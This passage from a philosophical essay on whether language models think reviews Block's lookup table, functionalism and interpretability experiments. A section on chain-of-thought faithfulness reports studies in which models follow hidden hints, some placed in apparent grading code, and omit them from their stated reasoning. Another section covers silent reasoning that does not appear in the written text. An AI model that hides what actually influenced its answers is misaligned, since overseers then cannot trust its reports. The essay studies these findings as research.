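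This objection doesn't damage Block's argument. He raises it himself, estimating roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's talk, and replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Someone could add that an intelligent system must also avoid this explosion in the number of cases. Block answers that this concedes his point, since the added requirement concerns the system's internal workings. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But no question asked within the hour can expose the table, because the programmers have prepared for all of them.

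The arithmetic also doesn't show that a language model thinks. A calculator that adds any two eight-digit numbers has no table of some 10¹⁶ sums, and it computes the answers without, on most people's view, thinking. Block imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would have typed. It needs no giant table, yet he says that while you are doing philosophy it is only computing trajectories. (Chalmers would want to know whether it reproduces the brain's causal organisation.)

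Block also suggests a less exotic system, a hybrid with a modest stock of prepared conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take something similar as their null hypothesis, the mundane explanation that evidence has to rule out. They point out that neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no principle to learn. They think language models do more than this, but counting possible strings could not establish it, because a compressed mixture of recall and shortcuts would also fit in a model's weights.

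### What functionalism asks for

Functionalism offers an account of what the table lacks. It grew partly out of a problem with behaviourism, the view that a mental state is just a tendency to behave in some way. Someone who wants an ice cream will normally take one that you hold out, but not if they think it's axle grease. Neither a desire nor a belief can be defined by the behaviour it produces on its own, because how someone acts depends on both.

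Functionalists therefore define mental states together. They start with a description of how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions affect one another, and replace the names of the states with blanks. A system believes that this is an ice cream if it has a set of states that fit all the blanks at once, and one of them fits the blank for that belief, whatever material the system is made of.

Two systems can match in more than one way, though, and arguments about language models often slide between them.

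Two systems match in input and output if they give the same outputs for every possible series of inputs. Block's table could match Aunt Bertha in this sense for an hour.

For two systems to match in causal roles, the states between input and output must match too. There must be a mapping between the systems' states that preserves what causes what. Chalmers sets a similar condition for running a computation, but here the states are ones such as believing and wanting. The lookup table fails this condition. Aunt Bertha's belief that her nephew is unreliable affects what she says about trains, money and Christmas, but no single state in the table affects all those answers. It has only a vast number of separate entries, some of which mention the nephew.

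Matching in algorithm is stricter still, because the two systems must also get from one state to the next by the same steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a child who carries the one both add 36 and 59 to get 95, but their algorithms differ because Haiku combines a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit.

Requiring the same algorithm seems too strict. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours. For example, one species might draw inferences directly from sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical code. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent. If thought requires more than matching outputs but less than matching algorithms, it is natural to look at causal roles, which are the subject of functionalism in the usual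 sense.

Block doubts that even this is enough. He mentions bodies run by a crew of tiny people who together play the roles of all our mental states. Many people feel that such a body would have no mind, an intuition much like the one behind the Chinese room. A functionalist can reply that it does have a mind and still deny that the table has one, because the crew has states with the right causal roles and the table doesn't. Functionalists sometimes reply instead that inner differences can't matter if they never affect behaviour, but the table undermines that reply.

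A model's states can also play only some of the roles that a person's mental states play. In the apple problem, the subtraction may produce a state in the model that the addition then uses. That state would play the role of a thought about how many apples are left, even if the model had nothing like the cook's hunger or boredom.

### Three theories of belief and one coding agent

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, has to repair a website that shows the wrong dates. It writes that the time-zone setting is wrong, changes the setting, runs the tests, and tries something else when they fail. Did it believe the setting was wrong?

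Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote them. By this standard, the agent has a good claim to having beliefs and desires. But inner workings don't directly matter on this view, so Block's table has a good claim too. An interpretationist can reply that the best explanation of the table's replies is that it's a table, but this explanation relies on the table's inner workings.

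On a dispositional view, to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true. Whether an agent believes its diagnosis therefore depends on whether it would, for example, fix the same setting in a second file, warn someone who had relied on the old dates, and give the same diagnosis if the question were worded differently. An agent that changes its answer when someone rephrases the question doesn't have a stable disposition, whatever it wrote the first time. The table is a problem for this view too, because it has all the verbal dispositions of the person it copies.

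Representationalists, such as Fodor and Fred Dretske, require an inner state that represents the setting as wrong and plays the right part in producing behaviour. The table has no such state. A language model might, and researchers can look for one because they can read and change every number inside the model. But a model may represent a wrong time zone without believing the time zone is wrong, for example when it is considering the idea or writing a story about a programmer. Some philosophers therefore also ask whether a model marks what it represents as true or false, and whether that mark affects the words it produces. Researchers disagree about whether current evidence shows that models do this.

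### Representations without settled goals

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) review what different theories require for an inner state to represent something in the world. Depending on the theory, the state must carry information about that thing, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, or come from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all of these conditions.

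One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Small separate programs called probes used the model's internal activity to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of only 1.7%. However, a powerful enough probe could have computed the board from a record of the moves, so its accuracy alone didn't show that the model represented the board. The researchers therefore changed the internal activity that seemed to represent a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a test of GPT-3, which was trained only on text. Given the numerical codes for some shades of red, it could produce suitable codes for shades of blue.

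The experiments leave room for doubt about what the states represent. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board exactly, so any state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated fact about the text, and the model has only encountered text. The edits show that the model uses the state, but they don't settle whether it means "there is a black piece here" or "these tokens can come next". Goldstein and Levinstein partly concede this by calling the rules of Othello a kind of grammar, and they rely on richer cases, such as the positions of cities, to support the claim that the states represent the world. Someone who ties a state's content to its history would try to settle the question by looking at how the state arose. I think the evidence for structured, causally active inner states is strong, and the evidence about their content is weaker.

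Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about beliefs and desires, which also require dispositions to act. Coding agents seem to pursue goals when they break a task into parts, write and follow plans, and change course when something fails. But the goal comes from the user's prompt, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and post-training may produce only shallow habits that a change of wording can upset. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

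They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This reply works only if the agent is stable within its conversation. Or perhaps one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour, and the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. That is harder to test, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. They leave the question open and call for experiments on whether a model's strategies in games persist when the prompt changes.

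### Starting from what a chatbot plainly does

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers that it's Paris, or that it corrects itself when told it has named the wrong author for a book. They think it is a mistake to start with theories of representation or with a model's inner workings.

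The rest of Cappelen and Dever's argument infers some mental states from others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. A system that can choose actions to suit its goals and answers to suit questions can reason. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They don't rely on functionalism, and they treat these steps as reasonable inferences that strong contrary evidence could overturn. They don't think odd mistakes are strong evidence against a mind, since nobody concludes that children lack minds because they make things up, or that adults do because they remember events that never happened.

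Most of the connections are plausible, so the argument depends on the first observation. Block's table would also answer "Paris" and accept corrections. If observing this is enough, the table understands. But if learning how the table works would make us withdraw the observation, then how a language model works matters too. Cappelen and Dever can reply that nobody will ever meet such a table, and that we credit other people with understanding without examining their neurons. But people have been wrong about real machines. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary wanted him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, the program he had written. A language model has also learned from a huge number of human answers, which is a particular reason to check how it produces its own. Cappelen and Dever's observations are evidence of understanding, but they can't replace that check.

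### "It only multiplies matrices"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for arguing that a system can't have some mental capacity because a simpler description of its workings is true, for example that it only multiplies matrices (grids of numbers) or predicts the next token. Many sceptics reason this way about language models. As with Sandy's cash registers in Hofstadter's dialogue, the reasoning would prove too much. It would also imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it's only hammers hitting strings, and that a brain can't think because it only fires neurons. Turing similarly wrote that if you describe the method by which a machine might do something impressive, people tend to find the method "really rather base".

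A language model does run on matrix multiplication, but that description doesn't identify what the model is calculating, since matrix multiplication can blur a photograph, forecast the weather or carry out a proof. "It only predicts the next token" also leaves this open, because it describes what pretraining rewards and not how the model does it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, where the next word is easier to predict with some grasp of physics.

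A low-level description can still support a good argument if someone shows that a system of that kind can't do what the capacity requires. For instance, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't do some long calculations in a single run. That limit no longer rules them out if the model can write down intermediate results and read them back. Rejecting the fallacy also doesn't give any positive reason to think that a model reasons.

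Such a reason has to come from experiments on trained models. Some of these experiments test behaviour, and their questions must be new to the model, which may otherwise have memorised the answers. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which a model learns commands such as "jump twice" and then has to carry out combinations that were left out of its training. Early neural networks did poorly on these tests, but Millière and Buckner report that many transformers have since reached good or perfect scores, some after changes to their design or training data. Even so, *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) warns against inferring an interesting capacity from impressive behaviour alone. For example, a program that labels pictures of cats and dogs "animal" may have no general representation of animals.

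The same correct answers can come from different internal processes, as a study of modular addition (addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock) shows. Goldstein and Levinstein recount that the model first memorised its training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method, which amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and adding the angles. It then discarded what it had memorised. Its answers to the training questions were perfect before and after, so they couldn't reveal the change.

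For the apple problem, the evidence would be that the model still answers correctly when the numbers, wording and sentence order change, and that it has an inner state that tracks how many apples are left after lunch. If researchers replace the state for 3 with the state for 5, the model should answer 11 instead of 9. If the question is whether four people can have an apple each before the delivery arrives, the same replacement should change the answer from no to yes. By contrast, changing one entry in Block's table would alter only one reply. A state that affects many answers in the appropriate way has at least part of the causal role of a thought about apples.

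## Is the reasoning a model writes down the reasoning it uses?

In the apple problem, the model also writes the 3 down, and a written 3 is much easier to change than an internal state. If the written steps are part of the reasoning, changing them should change the answer, at least when the problem is hard enough for the model to need them. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it some other way.

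### Why written steps can add computing power

The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in sequence before it writes a token. A longer prompt gives each layer more vectors to process in parallel but doesn't add layers, so it doesn't raise that limit.

Some tasks need more steps than one run of the model allows. A twelve-sided die fits into a matching mould in 60 ways. Suppose someone reads out a list of rotations and asks how the die ends up. Because the order matters, counting how often each rotation occurs isn't enough. (It would be for a dial with 60 positions, since one can add up the turns and take the remainder.) Combining neighbouring rotations in pairs, and then combining the results in pairs, is quicker than going one by one. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers. Writing makes the task easy because the model can write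 down the orientation after each rotation, and the next step needs only that note and the next rotation.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an abstract version of this problem, and the models behaved accordingly. Models that wrote out every intermediate result were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the finished text with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models that had learned to answer without writing could follow only the start of a long list: about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

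In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out in general how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. Their results cover yes-or-no questions about an input of n tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
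| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, which a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Enough to follow any finite automaton, such as the die with its 60 orientations |
| Polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row comes from two results. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a transformer can imitate t of its steps by writing t tokens. In symbols,

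TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

where TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and CoT(t(n)) those that a transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. In the other direction, a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly t(n)² + n² steps, so a polynomial amount of writing can't take the transformer beyond P. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) has a similar result for circuits, in which T written tokens are enough for any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

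These theorems show what a transformer with suitable weights could do, but training may not find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also idealise the transformer somewhat, and their limit on models that don't write out steps depends on standard conjectures in complexity theory. He and colleagues described the rotation problem in words to Qwen3-32B, a much larger model. When it wrote out its steps, it got 62% right with four rotations but only 29% with eight. Without written steps, it got at most 3%.

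Even so, the theorems help locate the reasoning. One run through the layers can't solve a long enough problem of this kind, so a model that reliably gets it right must do part of the work by writing and rereading.

Writing can also help when depth isn't the problem. Training texts tend to discuss closely related things together, so a model may have learned how A bears on B and how B bears on C without ever meeting A and C in the same text. Writing B down lets it use the two links it has learned well instead of guessing how A bears on C. Lombrozo's *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* compares this with how people learn by explaining things to themselves. In her example, GPT-4 is asked whether 420 is 60% of 700 and answers no. It then writes out 0.60 × 700 = 420 and corrects itself without receiving any new information.

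### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Most questions are not long lists of rotations, so only experiments can show whether a model uses what it writes to answer them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the first such experiments, on a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, the researchers cut the written steps short and made the model answer at once. The model's answer with the steps differed from its answer without them less than 10% of the time on school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

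They also put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owned at least four, and asked what share of the population owned at least four, which is 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in the model's working, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The model was clearly using the number in its text. Across the eight sets, how much the answer depended on the steps was only weakly related to how much the steps improved accuracy. Larger models mostly depended less on their steps.

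A newer experiment of this kind suggests that how much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Google's Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, whose word problems resemble the one about apples. The figure was 22.3% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu had changed numbers in GSM8K but statements in the other two, so to test whether this explained the difference, they also changed numbers in long arithmetic problems. The model then gave wrong answers 64.5% of the time. (Human checkers found that the scoring had exaggerated the errors on BIG-Bench Hard. In a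 random sample they counted 24% instead of 44%, still more than on the easier sets.) A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 was much harder to mislead, giving wrong answers 16.8% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard.

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is decorative on easy tasks and that models rely on it for hard ones. I think "decorative" goes too far. A pupil who finds "23 − 20 = 7" in their own working may correct it to 3 and carry on, but a correct line could still have helped them. A model can likewise redo a corrupted step, because it can still read the question. A wrong answer after a corrupted step is good evidence that the model used the step, but a right answer is only weak evidence that it normally ignores such steps.

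On hard mathematics, current reasoning models plainly need their text. When He and colleagues replaced the whole thinking passage with filler and made four models answer immediately, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the AIME 2024 competition. Putting the sentences in random order lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but this doesn't show that the order of the reasoning is unimportant, because a finished passage usually states the answer somewhere and the model only has to find it. When the researchers kept just the first half of the passage, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the AIME questions right, and that half already contained the answer to 38% of them. These tests show that the model reads its answer off the text. Testing whether the earlier steps helped to produce that answer requires changing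 the text while the model is still writing, as Jia and Mu did.

### Causes that the text leaves out

A model may depend on its written steps and still not mention something that influenced them. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, an Anthropic team tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

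Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Some hints came from the user, while others were hidden in data attached to the question or in what looked like the code for marking it. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Three ways of judging the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models without reasoning training did worse, rarely mentioning the hint.

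A keyword search in Young's study found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. But a final answer is usually a short case for the chosen option, and a person writing one might also leave out where the idea came from.

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer even when it leaves out a hint the model used. The model might take the hinted option as a guess, work through the question and conclude that the option is correct. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of its tests takes responses that don't mention the hint and replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning had some effect on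 it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two properties of written reasoning. Reasoning is complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. Hint experiments test completeness, while cutting or corrupting the steps tests necessity. Reasoning can be necessary without being complete, as when a model leaves out a hint that affected its answer but still relies on the calculation it wrote down.

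### Answers after rows of dots

Wei and colleagues, and Lanham and colleagues a year later, found that rows of dots could not replace written steps. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use the dots. One of their tasks gives a model a list of short strings of digits and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. A four-layer model failed at this task when it had to answer immediately, but it answered correctly every time when dots came before the answer.

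The dots can help because the model computes a vector at every position, whatever token is there. At each dot, the model can use one layer to add up a different pair of strings and the next layer to look for a third string that completes the sum. At the answer position, it then checks whether it found one at any dot. It can do this work at all the dots at the same time, so they add width but no depth, and a transformer with dots stays within TC⁰. The dots would not help with a long list of rotations. The models were also hard to teach. They learned to use the dots from examples that spelled out the separate sums, but not from examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

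Some large models now benefit from filler without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler between the question and the answer. This raised accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Counting or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots. A large Qwen model, however, gained only a little on one task and nothing on another.

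Brauer and colleagues then looked at what the models computed at the dots by converting the internal states at each dot into the tokens those states most favoured. One question asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, which is 74 + 6 = 80. On questions like this, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the sum was missing. To test whether the models used these states, the researchers copied them from one problem to another, using systems of equations. This changed the answer about 35% of the time, but produced the other problem's exact answer only 6% of the time.

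So a model can work through intermediate steps without expressing them in what it writes, which is a simple case of silent reasoning. This doesn't show that ordinary written steps work the same way as filler dots. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working for the equations, each value appeared in its internal states just before the model wrote it. When it wrote dots instead, the same values were spread across the dots, much as a single run of the model works through them layer by layer.

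### Working, explanation and padding

These experiments make it possible to distinguish kinds of written reasoning that look the same on the page. In the apple problem, the line "23 − 20 = 3" is part of the calculation if a later run of the model uses the 3 to get 9. If the model had already settled on 9 before writing anything, the same line is an explanation after the fact.

An explanation given after the fact can be true or false. A mathematician may guess a theorem and prove it a year later, and the proof is a good reason to believe the theorem even though it isn't why the mathematician first believed it. But when a model gives a legal argument for option B and would have chosen C without a hint pointing to B, the argument is a false explanation of its choice.

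Other text does neither job. A model may keep checking and reconsidering long after its answer is fixed, and researchers cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) call this "performative". Others cited there suggest treating a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state", more like marks on scratch paper than a message to a reader. Those marks can be essential to a calculation and still explain it poorly. The dots are an extreme case, since the model uses their positions but the tokens themselves mean nothing.

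A long response can mix all of these, so it makes little sense to ask whether models' written reasoning in general is real. The case for counting written reasoning as part of thinking is strongest for working, because what the model writes affects what it does next.

### People who give the wrong reasons

People also leave out causes when they explain their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asking passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference. In another experiment, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" became more likely to name Tide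 when asked for a detergent. They tended to give other reasons for the choice, such as that Tide was the best-known brand.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their judgments and instead infer a plausible cause from common beliefs about why people do things, much as an onlooker would. Similarly, a model may follow a hint and then give a textbook reason for its choice.

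Nobody concludes from these results that the shoppers couldn't think. By the same standard, a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't show that it can't think. The omission is evidence against the model's self-knowledge, or at least against the reliability of its reports. It would be strange to require a thinker to list everything that influenced its reasoning, because no person can do that.

The comparison is imperfect because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, while a model writes its chain of thought before its answer. Someone thinking aloud is a closer human counterpart. Choosing between identical stockings may also involve little reasoning. But people do sometimes miss flaws in their own arguments that they are able to recognize. Lombrozo describes a study in which participants unknowingly evaluated arguments they had given earlier and rejected the invalid ones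 about two-thirds of the time.

Whether the stated reasons are the real ones matters more for a language model than for a shopper. We have many reasons to believe that a shopper thinks besides what the shopper says about stockings, but people often cite a model's written reasoning as the evidence that it thinks. If that text is an explanation after the fact, it is much weaker evidence, and the case for thought has to rest on what happens in the model's layers. But if corrupting a step leads to a correspondingly wrong answer, the text was part of the process, even if the model couldn't sensibly explain it afterwards.

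### A model as a larger system's inner speech

A language model may be more like the voice in a thinker's head than like a thinker. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, argues that a model trained only on text lacks much of what an agent needs, including lasting memories, stable goals and a point of view of its own. He calls such models "agent smoothies" because they blend the words of millions of people. But he thinks one could serve as inner speech in a system whose other parts see, remember and act.

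Buckner starts from Vygotsky's view that children talk to themselves partly to control what they do, as when a child recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying a shoelace. The philosopher Andy Clark lists several uses of language in thinking, such as holding information in memory, directing attention and breaking a plan into parts. Buckner's examples of machines that use language in this way include a Google robot called Inner Monologue. One component describes the scene in words and another reports whether the last action worked. A language model reads both and writes the next instruction. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system so, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

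The evidence on memory supports the proposal. Adults who have to repeat sentences while finding their bearings get worse at combining the shape of a room with other landmarks, which suggests that they normally use inner speech for this. Erasing a model's text interferes in a similar way, and reduces its accuracy on the rotation problem to chance.

The evidence that the words coordinate the rest of a system is weaker. Buckner cites Tree of Thoughts, a program in which a language model proposes and evaluates partial solutions. It solved 74% of puzzles in which the player must make 24 from four given numbers, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4 alone. However, the program also had a search procedure and could run the model many more times, so the gain may not come from the words. A better test for the robot would be to tell it in words that an action had succeeded when the camera showed that it hadn't,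 and see whether it acted on the words or the image. On Vygotsky's account, talking to themselves also changes how children plan and pay attention as they grow up. Google's researchers instead joined ready-made components without further training, so the words could steer the other parts but had not changed how they worked.

Buckner considers an objection from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, who doubts that inner speech can be both a sound in the head and a thought that interprets itself. Something else would have to work out what the sound means. The same is true of a language model's text, which does nothing until the model's layers process it again. The text can still be useful, but it can't be all of the reasoning.

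Differences between people support the same conclusion. Those who report little inner speech do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but they seem about as good as others at switching between tasks. Buckner concludes that inner speech is one of several aids to thinking. If a model's text plays the same role, some of the thinking has to happen elsewhere. In the systems he describes, it could happen in the components for perception, memory and planning, but in a language model on its own, it could happen only in the layers.

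## Do models reason silently, and can they report it?

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a person has to think of a spider, which the sentence doesn't mention. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, completes it with "8" without writing anything first. It may have an internal state that represents the spider, or it may skip that step, for example because webs and the number eight often occurred together in its training text.

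Earlier studies had found that models take reasoning steps they don't write out. In 2025, the Anthropic team that traced sums inside Claude 3.5 Haiku also asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represented Texas before answering "Austin", and when the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered "Sacramento". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) offer a more general way to find such steps, and they test what models do with them.

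### Reading words that a model hasn't written

Gurnee and colleagues use a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find which words a token's vector at an intermediate layer tends to make the model write, either immediately or later.

Take the vector h(ℓ, t) at layer ℓ and position t, and change it very slightly. This changes the vectors in the top layer, both at position t and at later positions t′. For tiny changes the effect is proportional, so a table of numbers, called a Jacobian, can record how much each entry in a top-layer vector changes for a given change in each entry of h(ℓ, t). The researchers average these tables over many positions in 1,000 passages of text:

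J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(top, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], for all t′ ≥ t

The average, written E, separates what a state generally makes the model more likely to say from what the state does in one passage. In the question about webs, a state for "spider" helps produce "8", but over many passages it mostly makes the word "spider" more likely.

To read a particular state h, the researchers multiply it by J(ℓ), which estimates the top-layer vector that such a state tends to produce. They then apply the model's normal last step:

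lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that the state makes the model likely to produce. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and treats every state as if it came from the top layer, so it works poorly on earlier layers. Another tool, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

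The J-lens gives every token a direction at each layer, its J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of states that one can build by adding together positive amounts of a few of these vectors:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0

The researchers usually allow at most 25 vectors. Without a limit, the definition would exclude almost nothing, because enough J-lens vectors can add up to almost any state. With the limit, they can split any state into its closest match in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's states. The lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, shows the unwritten words in the middle layers, and shows the token that the model is about to write in the last few.

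### Intermediate steps

For the sentence about webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. This could be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer, so the researchers tested it. When they replaced the spider vector with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model answered "6".

They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

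The spider vector may already contain some of the vector for 8, in which case the swap would also insert the answer. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, at different layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it computes the answer.

They also represented each concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that hinted at it in different ways. They split this average into its J-space part and the remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, although it made up only about 10–15% of the variation. Swapping the remainder worked 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space part fixed. Most of the effect on the answer therefore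 passes through the J-space.

Some examples involve more than one silent step. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. The lens shows 21 reaching the top of the list first, then 42 a few layers later, and 49 only near the end. A separate method, which copies states from one run of the model into another, produced effects at the same depths. Sonnet 4.5 also plans rhymes. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," "fight" is active before the model starts the next line, which ends with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

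Anthropic invited several responses to the paper and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For one of them, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, and two other researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller Chinese model with public weights. The results were mixed. The tests on rhyme and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be because the three researchers made mistakes or because the model is weaker. Swapping the intermediate concept changed answers to two-step questions, but swapping the answer itself worked better.

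That last result allows a simpler explanation. The vector for Paris may be roughly a general "Frenchness" plus a direction for capital cities. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then add the two together without first identifying France. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to rule this out. The difference in timing in Claude is evidence against this simpler explanation, and Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. The evidence for silent steps is strong for the Claude models and weaker for Qwen.

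### One swap and four answers

A person who thinks of France can use the thought to answer many questions. The researchers tested whether a model's states are as flexible by giving it several prompts about France, such as "the capital of France is", and making the same change inside the model each time.

The change works as follows. At each position, they measure how much of the France vector and of the China vector the state contains, and exchange the two amounts. If V holds the two vectors side by side, c holds the two amounts and σ exchanges them, the new state is

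h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Suppose a state contains 5 units of France and 0.5 of China. The swap subtracts 4.5 units of France and adds 4.5 of China, leaving 0.5 of France and 5 of China. Nothing else in the state changes, and the prompt still contains the word "France". The researchers make this swap at every position, across a band of middle layers.

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, the answers changed as follows:

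| Question about France | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Paris | Beijing |
| Language | French | Chinese |
| Continent | Europe | Asia |
| Currency | Euro | Yuan |

A single edit changed all four answers, which shouldn't have happened if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. Even if Nanda's simpler explanation is right and the edit replaces "Frenchness" with "Chineseness", the model still uses the same state to produce four different answers.

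But countries were the easiest case. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer ranked first in 76 swaps (40%) at normal strength and 101 (53%) at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly active.

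So at normal strength, swapping 3 for 5 in the apple problem would probably not change the model's answer. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it in directions that don't match the number tokens. The ordered results in the longer sum show that at least some numbers appear in the J-space.

### What the model does without its J-space

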